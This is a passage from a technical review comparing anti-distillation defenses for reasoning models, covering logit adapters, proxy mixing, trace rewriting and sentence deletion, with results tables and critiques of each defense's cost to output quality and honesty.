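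The comparison covers only the 50 tokens to which the worsened proxy assigns the highest probability. This keeps the adapter from scoring well with bizarre tokens, which is the easy way to raise the divergence in DOGe. A separate utility loss penalizes changes to the teacher's own 50 most likely tokens. It also keeps the output compatible with predictions from one of the teacher's middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favor smoother wording.

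The utility loss and the anti-distillation loss often pull the adapter in different directions. If $g_u$ and $g_a$ are their gradients, the update follows

$$d = g_u + \lambda g_a, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\Big)$$

with κ set to 0.5. Suppose $g_a$ is (1, 0). If $g_u$ is (1, 1), following it already makes enough progress against distillation, so λ is 0 and the update is just $g_u$. If $g_u$ is (−1, 1), the two conflict. Then λ is 1.5, and the update becomes (0.5, 1), which still serves utility but no longer undoes the protection. Dao and colleagues prove that, apart from a tiny constant they add for numerical stability, this is the smallest change to $g_u$ that guarantees the required progress on a very small step. The guarantee concerns the anti-distillation loss, which is only a stand-in for how badly a real student will learn.

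The CALA experiments used the teacher and student from the first antidistillation sampling experiments (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) and a Qwen2.5-1.5B proxy. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and pairs each CALA setting with a similar setting of antidistillation sampling.

| CALA dial δ | Teacher, CALA | Student, CALA | Teacher, antidistillation sampling | Student, antidistillation sampling |
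|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.4 | 56.1 | 89.2 | 60.5 |
| 0.75 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 84.5 | 56.3 |
| 0.80 | 79.9 | 47.7 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| 0.85 | 68.2 | 39.2 | 66.3 | 40.4 |

CALA does better in every row, by between one and five points. But the mildest setting gives hardly any protection, because a student trained on ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.9 reached 57.5%, and the teacher also scored 89.4% there. The student falls below its undistilled baseline of 43.5% only in the last row, where the teacher has lost about 21 points. In Allouah and colleagues' test, the undistilled baseline was below 1%. Small changes to the setting also have a large effect near the top of its range. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the teacher's score by nearly 12 points.

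On the other benchmarks, for which Dao and colleagues report single runs, the student keeps more of the benefit of distillation. Between the mildest and strongest settings, the teacher's MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 63.5% and the student's fell from 50.9% to 47.0%, compared with 25.6% for a student without distillation. On MATH, the teacher fell from 61.6% to 45.6% and the student from 13.5% to 10.9%, compared with 9.7% without distillation.

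The protection also depends on the student. A Gemma-2-2B student scored lower with CALA than with antidistillation sampling at every setting. But a Qwen2.5-3B student, from the same family as the proxy, scored 67.7% on GSM8K with CALA at its strongest setting, above its teacher's 65.1%. With antidistillation sampling, that student scored 54.3%.

It is unclear how much the virtual step and the conflict rule contribute. Dao and colleagues report that at a teacher accuracy of about 65% to 67%, removing the virtual step raised the student's score from 34.2% to 41.0%, and removing the conflict rule raised it to 42.0%. But the 34.2% came from one run of the full method, and three runs at that setting averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5, so chance could explain both differences. The penalty for departing from the original teacher clearly matters, because without it the teacher's accuracy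 at δ = 0.80 was 51% instead of 79%.

The reduction in computation is much clearer. On one H100 graphics processor, a batch took 25.8 seconds without a defense, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling. CALA's peak memory use was 20 gigabytes, nearly the same as the undefended teacher's, while antidistillation sampling used 39.

### Mixing in a weaker model

Product-of-Experts, or PoE, needs no training at all. Allouah and colleagues derived it from the same exponential rule that justifies antidistillation sampling, but they replaced the gradient-based value of an output with a simpler measure, the gap between how likely the teacher and the proxy consider it:

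$$v = \log p - \log q$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the proxy's. A large gap marks something that the teacher knows and the proxy doesn't, so a student probably has more to learn from it. Substituting this value into the general rule gives

$$p \cdot e^{-\gamma(\log p - \log q)} = p^{\,1-\gamma}\, q^{\,\gamma}$$

which the provider rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature other than 1, it first raises the product to the power 1/*T*. With γ = 0 the customer gets the original teacher, and with γ = 1 the customer gets the proxy. Like antidistillation sampling, PoE applies its rule one token at a time.

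In the earlier airplane problem, suppose the teacher has reached "three quarters of 96 is" and assigns a probability of 98% to 72 and 2% to a wrong number. The proxy assigns them 60% and 40%. At γ = 0.65 and a temperature of 1, the wrong number's probability rises to about 16%. If both models had assigned the same probabilities, nothing would have changed. PoE therefore changes the probabilities most where the teacher is better than the proxy, which is where customers have most reason to pay for the teacher.

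Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher and student as in the CALA tests, along with a Qwen2.5-3B proxy. They measured these accuracies, in percent, for passive students, which train on the traces as received. The last column compares generation time with that of the undefended teacher.

| Benchmark | Defense | Teacher | Student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 1.0 |
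| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | PoE, γ = 0.65 | 81.6 | 39 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| MATH | PoE, γ = 0.75 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, PoE takes a little over half the generation time of antidistillation sampling and gives somewhat weaker protection, though the difference in protection largely disappears against students that reweight the traces. But at these settings the proxy influences every token more than the teacher does. In Dao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-3B itself reached about 78% on GSM8K after training on mildly defended traces, so customers of the 7-billion-parameter PoE teacher get answers that score only a few points higher than those of a trained 3-billion-parameter model.

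PoE is easier to tune than antidistillation sampling. Switching to a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy made the teacher's accuracy collapse under antidistillation sampling, but with PoE the teacher still scored 78.0% on GSM8K, because the mixture always lies between two reasonable language models. PoE also needs no task loss.

Moving toward the proxy and moving away from it could both hinder distillation. PoE moves toward the proxy, making the text less informative by leaving out some of what a weaker model wouldn't have written. DOGe moves away by adding material that a weaker model wouldn't have written and that is meant to be useless or misleading. But text far from the proxy's predictions can still be good training data, as a brilliant solution would be. The reasoning behind PoE is therefore easier to justify, although PoE limits how much better than the proxy the defended teacher can be.

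### Disagreement between laboratories

The published accuracies don't show which of these methods protects best, because two papers report different results for the same method. Allouah et al. and Dao et al. both tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K with the same teacher, proxy and student. In Allouah et al., the student scored 34% when the teacher scored about 82%. In Dao et al., the student scored 51% when the teacher scored about 79%, although the lower teacher accuracy should mean a stronger defense.

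That gap of 17 points is much larger than CALA's lead over antidistillation sampling or antidistillation sampling's lead over PoE. The two groups used different sampling temperatures, penalty weights and batch sizes, and any of these might explain the gap. Dao and colleagues also sampled from CALA at lower temperatures than from antidistillation sampling, so even their own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter. Fang and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable, because their copier has access to logits.

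### Serving the defenses

The methods differ more clearly in how a provider would run them.

| Method | Does a proxy run at serving time? | Is the distortion fixed after training? | Can the provider switch it on per request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | No | Yes, including its strength | Yes, by swapping output layers |
| Logit transformation | No | Yes, including its strength | Yes, by skipping the matrix |
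| CALA | No | The pattern is fixed, but δ sets its strength | Yes, by changing δ |
| PoE | Yes, once per token | There is no training, and γ sets the strength | Yes, by changing γ |

All four need a proxy that divides text into the same tokens as the teacher, at least in their current form. A company that already has a smaller model from the same family should be able to use that as the proxy.

The trained defenses take little compute to run because they don't use a proxy, but this also makes them harder to update. If a copier found a way around one, the provider would have to train a new output layer, matrix or adapter, while a PoE provider could swap in another proxy the same day. Li and colleagues present DOGe's permanence as an advantage because the protection stays in the weights even if the provider publishes them. But DOGe alters only the output layer, so someone with the weights could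 try to retrain that layer or train a student from the layers beneath it, which still contain the teacher's knowledge.

Switching the defense on per request would let a provider leave it off for trusted customers. With DOGe, the provider has to keep two output layers in memory and send each request to the right one. With CALA or PoE, it only has to change a number. *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes another way to do this. The provider prepares vectors that change the teacher's writing style and adds them to the teacher's internal activations only when a query looks malicious.

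Altering replies only for suspected copiers depends on recognizing them, and it could also help them undo the defense. A copier with one suspected account and one trusted account could send the same prompts from both, then use the pairs of altered and unaltered replies to train a model that reverses the alteration.

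## Can a finished reasoning trace be rewritten to read well but teach badly?

The defenses so far interfere with the teacher while it is writing, so an error they introduce can carry through to the answer. A provider can instead let the teacher finish, then edit the reasoning before the customer sees it. If the editor leaves the final answer unchanged, the teacher's accuracy can't fall. The editor can also use the whole trace, whereas a sampling rule has to choose each token before the rest is written.

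The table is an invented example showing a short trace for the earlier airplane problem (12 rows of eight seats, with passengers allowed in three quarters of them) and what three kinds of editing might do to it.

| Version | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Original | Hmm, let me count the seats first. 12 × 8 = 96. Three quarters of 96 is 72, so the answer is 72. Wait, the question asks for the empty seats. 96 − 72 = 24. Answer: 24. |
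| Self-talk removed, conclusions first | The airplane has 96 seats, since 12 × 8 = 96. Passengers may use 72 of them, since three quarters of 96 is 72. The number of empty seats is 24, since 96 − 72 = 24. Answer: 24. |
| Technical language | Total capacity is the product of row cardinality and row width. Under the admissible occupancy ratio, the vacant complement comprises one quarter of that product. Answer: 24. |
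| Key sentences deleted | 12 × 8 = 96. Three quarters of 96 is 72, so the answer is 72. 96 − 72 = 24. Answer: 24. |

### Removing self-talk

The second row imitates PART, a method from *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025). PART is based on the fact that people skim past "hmm" and "wait", while a student model in training has to predict those words like any others and does so badly.

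When the student trains on a token that the teacher wrote, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits has the squared length

$$\lVert \nabla_z L \rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for token *i* and $p_y$ is its probability for the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose there are three possible tokens. If the student gives the teacher's token 90% and the others 5% each, the gradient has a length of 0.12. If it gives the teacher's token 5% and one of the others 90%, the length is 1.31, nearly eleven times as much. Surprising tokens therefore have a much larger influence on training than expected ones.

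Ding and colleagues found many self-talk words among the tokens to which the student assigned low probability, and words like "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training. PART rewrites self-talk as plain statements and drops the first person. Keywords associated with self-talk fell from 2.9% of the text in the original traces to 0.4% in the rewritten ones.

The formula shows why these words matter to training, but it doesn't explain why removing them should hurt a student's math, since a large gradient on "Wait" mostly teaches the student to write "Wait". A more likely explanation is that the word introduces a useful habit. In the airplane trace, it comes just before the model detects that it has answered the wrong question. A student that never learns to interrupt itself may also not learn to go back and check its work. If so, self-talk contributes more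 to the reasoning than Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

### Putting conclusions first

PART's second step moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the work that supports it. Human readers are used to this order from mathematics, where a lemma is stated before its proof, but it is much harder for a student model, which can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. In the original airplane trace, the student predicts "96" after reading "12 × 8", whereas in the rewritten trace it has to predict "96" first. Training on such traces encourages the student to output a number first and the justification afterward.

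Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make both changes. They then trained a much smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4o's edits. The smaller model edits one segment of a trace at a time and adds about 4% to the computation of a large teacher such as DeepSeek-R1.

### PART's effect on students

The students were Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, much larger than those in the tests of antidistillation sampling. The table shows how many percentage points their scores fell when they trained on PART's traces instead of the originals. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 contain competition math problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the average score with the original traces and then with PART's. The first five students trained on about 17,000 traces. The last trained on about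 114,000, which the small model had rewritten.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | −13.5 | −6.3 | −2.4 | −3.9 | 32.4 → 25.9 |
| Math-7B | −9.0 | −10.6 | −5.9 | −5.2 | 49.9 → 42.3 |
| 7B-Instruct | −12.2 | −8.8 | −8.8 | −11.0 | 46.0 → 35.8 |
| 14B | −8.4 | −17.9 | −11.6 | −6.3 | 60.8 → 49.8 |
| 32B | −3.0 | −7.3 | −8.6 | −5.6 | 69.8 → 63.7 |
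| Math-7B, 114,000 traces | −11.9 | −18.1 | −11.1 | −8.7 | 56.1 → 43.6 |

Every student trained on rewritten traces scored lower on every benchmark, including programming and science, which is broader evidence than most defenses have. But the losses were moderate. With rewritten traces, the 14B student did about as well as the 7B math student trained on the originals, and the 32B student beat the 14B student trained on the originals. A copier could therefore make up for PART by training a student about twice as large, although that student would cost more to run.

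Collecting more rewritten traces looks like a worse option. The 7B math student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces and 49.9% after training on 17,000 originals, though the two sets came from different collections. Ding and colleagues compare their students only with students trained on the original traces, so the results don't show how much a copier still gains over using no teacher. They also report the two edits only in combination, so it's unclear whether removing the self-talk or changing the order harms students more.

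### Did the information survive?

Ding and colleagues compared PART's output with segment-by-segment summaries in three ways. First, they searched both for pieces of the original text, allowing small differences. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, they found 91% of the pieces in PART's traces and 18% in the summaries.

Next, they compared the texts using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. When they searched for the closest match to each original, they found its PART version 90.1% of the time and its summary 7.3% of the time. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 for the PART versions and 0.889 for the summaries. Since a summary that drops most of the text still scores 0.889, a score of 0.950 is weak evidence that a particular step survived.

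Finally, they asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces. Most judged PART's traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred PART's traces to the summaries. This is the most relevant of the three tests, but it is small, with 124 comparisons, half of them against the originals. The participants rated how informative the traces seemed, but didn't have to find a mistake in one or learn a method from it.

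### Asking a language model to make a trace unhelpful

Ma and colleagues gave the editor much more freedom. In their simplest version, they asked a second language model to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation" while keeping the correct answer, without specifying how.

The researchers then searched for a better instruction. At each of five steps, another language model proposed new instructions based on how well earlier ones had worked. To score an instruction, the researchers used it to rewrite the traces of 100 GSM8K problems, trained three proxy students on the results, and measured how far the students' accuracy fell on 100 other problems. The best-scoring instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that obscures the reasoning for non-specialists. The third row of the airplane table is an imitation of this style.

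With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, rewriting the traces lowered a Qwen2.5-1.5B student's score from 74.9% to 13.6% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 13.7% on MATH. The paper's headline "61.3% reduction" is the GSM8K drop in percentage points. Both lowered scores are within eight points of the student's scores after training on answers alone, so rewriting removed nearly all the benefit of training on the traces. A Llama-3.2-1B student did slightly worse on MATH when trained on rewritten traces (5.3%) than on answers alone (6.5%).

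A copier would notice this, though, because the same Qwen model scored 58.8% on GSM8K when Fang and colleagues trained it on ordinary correct solutions.

### Gradient-based rewriting

Ma and colleagues also tried to compute the most harmful edit directly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient method nudges the embeddings *E* of a finished trace in the direction that raises a proxy student's loss:

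$$E^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(E^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_E L\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within ε of its original value. In one version, *L* is the loss on held-out problems after a simulated training step, which takes a lot of computation. Another version needs less computation and uses the proxy's loss on the trace itself. After ten steps, the method replaces each altered embedding with the nearest real token and leaves the final answer unchanged. On GSM8K, this changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average.

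All the versions harmed students, but the written instructions did considerably more harm. A related method that swapped only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. Ma and colleagues don't establish why. Some of the calculated change may disappear when the method returns to real tokens. Another possible reason is that swapping individual words keeps all the steps of the solution in order, while a rewriter can merge or omit them.

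### Where the teacher's improvement comes from

Unusually for a defense, instruction-based rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the 7B teacher and corrected its mistakes while rewriting. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for other pairs of models, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher, before → after | Student, original → rewritten traces |
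|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8 → 89.3 | 57.7 → 23.6 |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

The improvement disappears when the rewriter is no stronger than the teacher. A company defending its best model has no stronger one to use, so the last two rows are a better guide for it. It could expect about the same accuracy for customers and a loss of 27 to 35 points for the student, which is still a large effect.

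When Ma and colleagues told the 7B teacher to solve the problems in the same technical style from the start, students stayed within 3% of the scores they reached with ordinary traces. But when a model of that size rewrote finished traces, the student lost 27.5 points, so obscure language alone doesn't explain the harm. A plausible reason is that a teacher has to write down the steps it needs to solve a problem, while a rewriter already has the solution and can make those steps vague.

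The same process can also plant a watermark by inserting a made-up equation, such as "x137 = 666", into a tenth of the traces. The provider can later ask a model it suspects was trained on the traces to complete the equation.

### Choosing sentences by the teacher's attention

A third approach only deletes sentences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) calls its method Thought Anchor Removals, or TARS. The ICML conference lists an earlier version as *Protecting the Trace* (2026), which calls the method TraceGuard.

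Thought anchors are sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. To find them, TARS uses the teacher's attention heads, the parts of the network that decide how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few keep returning to the same handful of sentences. Hartman and colleagues find these "receiver heads" once for each teacher, from 200 sample traces. The score of sentence *j* is then

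$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i > j+4} A_h(i, j)$$

where *R* is the set of receiver heads and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head *h* pays to sentence *j* from sentence *i*. The formula skips the next four sentences because adjacent sentences attend to each other anyway. Scoring a trace takes one forward pass through the teacher. The provider needs no proxy student and no gradients, so it doesn't have to guess what kind of model the copier will train.

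TARS orders its deletions by sentence type as well as by score. It identifies the types by looking for keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively". It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, then other sentences, using the score to rank sentences within each type. It always keeps the problem statement and the final answer. The sentences it deletes first are therefore largely the same ones that PART would rewrite. Ding and colleagues treat these sentences as nearly empty, while Hartman and colleagues treat them as central to the reasoning. Both can be right, since "Wait, the question asks for the empty seats" adds nothing to the arithmetic but determines the next step.

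This can hurt a student only if the student depends on the same sentences as the teacher. Hartman and colleagues compared how a DeepSeek teacher and a Llama student ranked the sentences of 128 traces. On MATH, distillation raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the agreement was already there before distillation.

Students generally did worse on GSM8K and MATH as the number of deleted sentences rose from 5 to 30. The method also hurt a Qwen3-1.7B student's performance on harder math problems when it was trained on the outputs of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. But it did not lower any of three students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and it had little effect on the smallest Llama's MATH score, which was already very low. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that TARS won't work where a teacher's reasoning doesn't use these kinds of sentences.

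### Can a copier recognize an altered trace?

Hartman and colleagues put detection at the center of the problem, because a copier who can spot altered traces can discard them or ask again. They describe the defense as a game in which the provider moves first:

$$\tilde D^* = \arg\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal B}\ \inf_{\mathcal A \in \mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[L(\mathcal A(\tilde D);\, x)\big]$$

The provider chooses altered data $\tilde D$, expecting the copier to respond with whichever training method $\mathcal A$ gives the lowest loss. The set $\mathcal B$ contains only data close enough to the teacher's normal output to escape notice. The equation motivates TARS, a defense that changes a few sentences instead of every token, but TARS doesn't solve the equation because doing so would be intractable.

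They also prove that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of deleted sentences, assuming that each token depends only on the *m* tokens before it. Under that assumption, only the *m* tokens after a deletion can reveal it, so *k* deletions produce at most about *km* suspicious tokens. In real traces, text further away can also reveal a deletion, for example by referring back to a check that is no longer there.

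The table shows two of the measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the table gives it as a multiple of its value for the original traces. The judge's score is a language model's overall rating from 1 to 5.

| Sentences deleted, at most | MATH, perplexity | MATH, judge | GSM8K, perplexity | GSM8K, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
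| 5 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.1 |

Five deletions by TARS are fairly hard to notice, but 15 ruin a GSM8K trace. These traces are so short that raising the limit from 25 to 30 deletions removes only about three more tokens. By then almost nothing is left to delete, so TARS is effectively withholding the trace.

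Antidistillation sampling raised perplexity on MATH by less than 7%, so TARS is easier to detect by perplexity. TARS scores better on measures of how far the wording and meaning have moved from the original, but a copier can't calculate those without the original trace. Repetition does expose antidistillation sampling. In another comparison by Hartman and colleagues, its traces contained about 600 repeated tokens each, which a simple script could find.

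PART's rewritten traces are also easy to recognize. Ding and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts self-talk words could identify 88.3% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They present this as an advantage because a provider could use it to recognize students trained on the traces, but a copier could use the same count to recognize the traces themselves.

Detecting altered replies helps a copier most when the provider alters only some of them, because the copier can discard those and train on the rest. If the provider alters every reply, nothing is left to train on, and the copier has to repair the traces or find another teacher model.

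### What the reader loses

A teacher model generates each token from the text before it, so its answer depends on the reasoning trace it wrote first, even though that trace isn't a full account of how it computed the answer. The answer doesn't depend on an edited version of the trace, because the teacher never used it.

Someone who only wants to check that 24 seats stay empty can do so from PART's version of the airplane trace, perhaps more easily than from the original. But that version no longer shows that the model nearly answered 72, which a customer deciding how far to trust the model on similar problems would want to know. TARS goes further and makes the teacher look surer than it was, because it deletes expressions of doubt first.

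With instruction-based rewriting, the reasoning shown to the customer may not be the teacher's. Whenever the rewriter corrected a wrong answer, the customer saw a solution that the teacher never reached, and the large gain on MATH means this happened often. The customer gets a better answer but is misled about which model can solve the problem.

Rewriting a trace to teach badly does the most harm to readers who want to learn from it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, took the idea for their defense from cognitive load theory, which concerns how people learn and advises teachers to avoid material that is needlessly hard to process. Their method deliberately makes traces harder to process. It reduces a trace to a list of abstract claims, merges neighboring steps, and has the teacher model write up the result in dense, formal language without the intermediate derivations.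 They report that the text still reads naturally. But if the theory is a good guide to what makes a trace hard for a model to learn from, it should be at least as good a guide for people.

Ma and colleagues have a similar problem, because they require a rewritten trace to keep the quality of the original, but their best instruction is to write text that non-specialists will struggle to follow. A language model rated the readability of 150 MATH traces only slightly lower after rewriting, at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.96. But a customer who needs help with a school math problem may struggle with jargon that a language model handles well.

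A provider could tell customers that it edits the reasoning, as it implicitly does when it labels a summary as a summary. But copiers would find out too, and a defense like TARS is meant to keep anyone who reads a trace, including customers, from noticing that something is missing.

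## How much output quality is lost for how much protection?

Most of these defenses have a strength setting, and turning it up hurts both the copier's student and the provider's customers. Researchers therefore run a defense at several strengths and plot a curve, with the teacher's accuracy on the horizontal axis and the student's on the vertical one. A good defense stays low and to the right, where customers get correct answers and students learn little. A horizontal line marks the student's accuracy without distillation, and only points below it leave the copier worse off than with no teacher.

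A less accurate teacher also teaches worse, so a protection method should be compared with raising the sampling temperature until teacher accuracy falls to the same level. The table does this for antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, using three-run averages from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, which introduced the CALA add-on. The third column is a straight-line estimate between the tested temperatures. It is rough because none of them gave a teacher accuracy between 60% and 88%.

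| Teacher accuracy | Student, antidistillation sampling | Student, higher temperature (estimate) | Protection beyond ordinary noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.2 | 60.5 | 57.4 | −3 |
| 84.5 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 1 |
| 79.1 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 6 |
| 66.3 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 16 |

In the first row, the student did better than one trained on ordinary samples, presumably by chance. A clear gap between the two students appears only after the teacher has lost about ten points. At the strongest setting, the teacher, which customers use, has lost 23 points and the copier's student has lost 17.

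### Why a single point misleads

The defense looks useless if only the second row is quoted and strong if only the fourth is. Results also differ between laboratories, as they did in the two GSM8K tests of antidistillation sampling.

The tradeoff also depends on the task. When Dao and colleagues ran the same four strengths on MATH, the teacher scored 58.2%, 57.9%, 58.8% and 59.9%, and the student stayed between 13.1% and 14.0%. Settings that did visible damage on GSM8K had almost no effect on MATH, so these four points don't form a tradeoff curve.

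Readers also can't compare studies by the strength setting, λ. In Hartman and colleagues' tests, the teacher scored 38.6% on GSM8K with λ at 0.08, while in Libon and colleagues' tests it kept at least 70% with λ as high as 0.107. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this by calculating the teacher's relative loss at each of its three strengths.

### DistillGuard

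Papers that propose a defense usually compare it with one or two others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine simple defenses with the same procedure. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 competition math problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang applied each defense to a copy of these answers and trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each altered copy.

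The paraphrasing defenses use a second language model to reword every answer lightly, moderately or heavily. The poisoning defenses replace 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher writes on request. The withholding defenses remove the reasoning or cut answers off at a fixed length.

The students took MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 Python programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model scores from 1 to 10). The last two columns give the teacher's scores after the same alteration, which reflect the output quality customers would receive. These scores are calculated from the proportional losses in the paper.

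| Defense | Student, math | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, math | Teacher, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78.4 | 89.6 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78.4 | 89.0 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75.4 | 98.8 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68.4 | 97.6 |
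| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| No reasoning | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 | 91.5 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75.2 | 98.8 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 | 98.8 |

Paraphrasing barely hurt the student. The math scores show no trend as the rewording gets heavier, and a score near 68% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way. Jiang concludes that a student can learn just as much from a correct answer that has been reworded without changing its meaning. The paraphraser made the outputs worse for customers, because it broke some of the teacher's working code.

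This is consistent with the large losses Ma and colleagues achieved by rewriting traces, because their rewriter could omit steps, whereas Jiang's had to preserve the content. Jiang's paraphraser was also a copy of the model the student started from, so it may have put the teacher's answers into wording the student could already predict easily.

Poisoning gives the provider little protection for a large loss in output quality. With 30% of the answers replaced, the accuracy of the math answers customers receive falls by 18 points, while the student's accuracy falls by about one. The student probably loses so little because the wrong answers err in many different ways, while the correct ones teach consistent methods. Only the conversation score falls steadily, and that drop is small.

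Removing the reasoning is the only defense that clearly worked, and it did so only on math. But the teacher's fall from 78.4% to 12.6% is odd, because in the procedure Jiang describes, the teacher finishes its answer before the defense strips the reasoning, so the answer should be as accurate as before. The stripping step may have cut away some final answers or left them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the student trained on the same damaged data, and the 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

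The results also don't include the student's score before training. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already capable, and if it had little to learn from this teacher, even a perfect defense would barely have changed its scores. Jiang tested only simple alterations to finished text, so the negative result doesn't cover defenses like antidistillation sampling, which use a proxy student to find tokens that harm a student's training.

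### Correct answers with broken reasoning

Tests of accuracy read only the final answer, so they miss damage to the reasoning before it.

Dao and colleagues found that replies under antidistillation sampling sometimes switched languages, contained meaningless tokens or became incoherent, yet still ended with the right answer. They call this "anti-distillation hacking", though the method doesn't train the teacher to game a test. It pushes unlikely tokens into the text, and the teacher often recovers before the end. When asked how many more cows a farmer needs, the teacher gave the correct number, two, but also repeated the word "Piston" about 300 times. The problems are milder under CALA, where the reply to the same question began with the stray word "absurd" and then repeated its whole reasoning as the answer.

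Dao and colleagues measured the loss in output quality by having GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rate the fluency of 100 replies per setting from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the math was right. The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K.

| Teacher accuracy, CALA / antidistillation sampling | Fluency, CALA | Fluency, antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 89.4 / 89.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
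| 83.0 / 84.5 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| 79.9 / 79.1 | 87.5 | 64.5 |
| 68.2 / 66.3 | 79.3 | 36.6 |

Between the first and third rows, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy by 10 points and its fluency by 32. Part of the steep fall in fluency comes from the judge's instructions, which require a score below 25 for any reply that contains non-English characters. The average of 64.5 therefore probably comes from a mix of clean and ruined replies. If clean replies score about 96 and ruined ones about 12, more than a third of the replies are ruined.

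CALA isn't always more fluent than antidistillation sampling. On MATH, CALA's fluency score fell from 94.0 to 73.5 as its strength increased, while antidistillation sampling's score stayed near 85 at every setting. However, antidistillation sampling also gave little protection on MATH at any of those settings.

Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning, so Dao and colleagues also checked 100 traces by hand without knowing which defense had produced them. The teacher's accuracy was about 79% under both defenses. Under antidistillation sampling, 40 of 50 final answers were correct, but only 31 of the 50 traces had correct, complete working that led to the answer. For CALA the numbers were 42 and 36. Almost a quarter of the correct answers under antidistillation sampling therefore came with faulty or incomplete working, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. The difference between the two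 defenses could easily be due to chance. The check included no undefended traces, so it doesn't show how many of the faults the defenses caused.

Accuracy is least informative about lost quality for defenses that edit a finished trace. TARS deletes influential sentences but leaves the final answer unchanged, so its accuracy never drops and its curve is a vertical line. But when Hartman and colleagues had a language model judge the MATH traces, TARS with up to 20 deletions scored 3.00 out of 5, about the same as antidistillation sampling at its strongest setting (2.97), even though antidistillation sampling lowered accuracy by 14.5 points.

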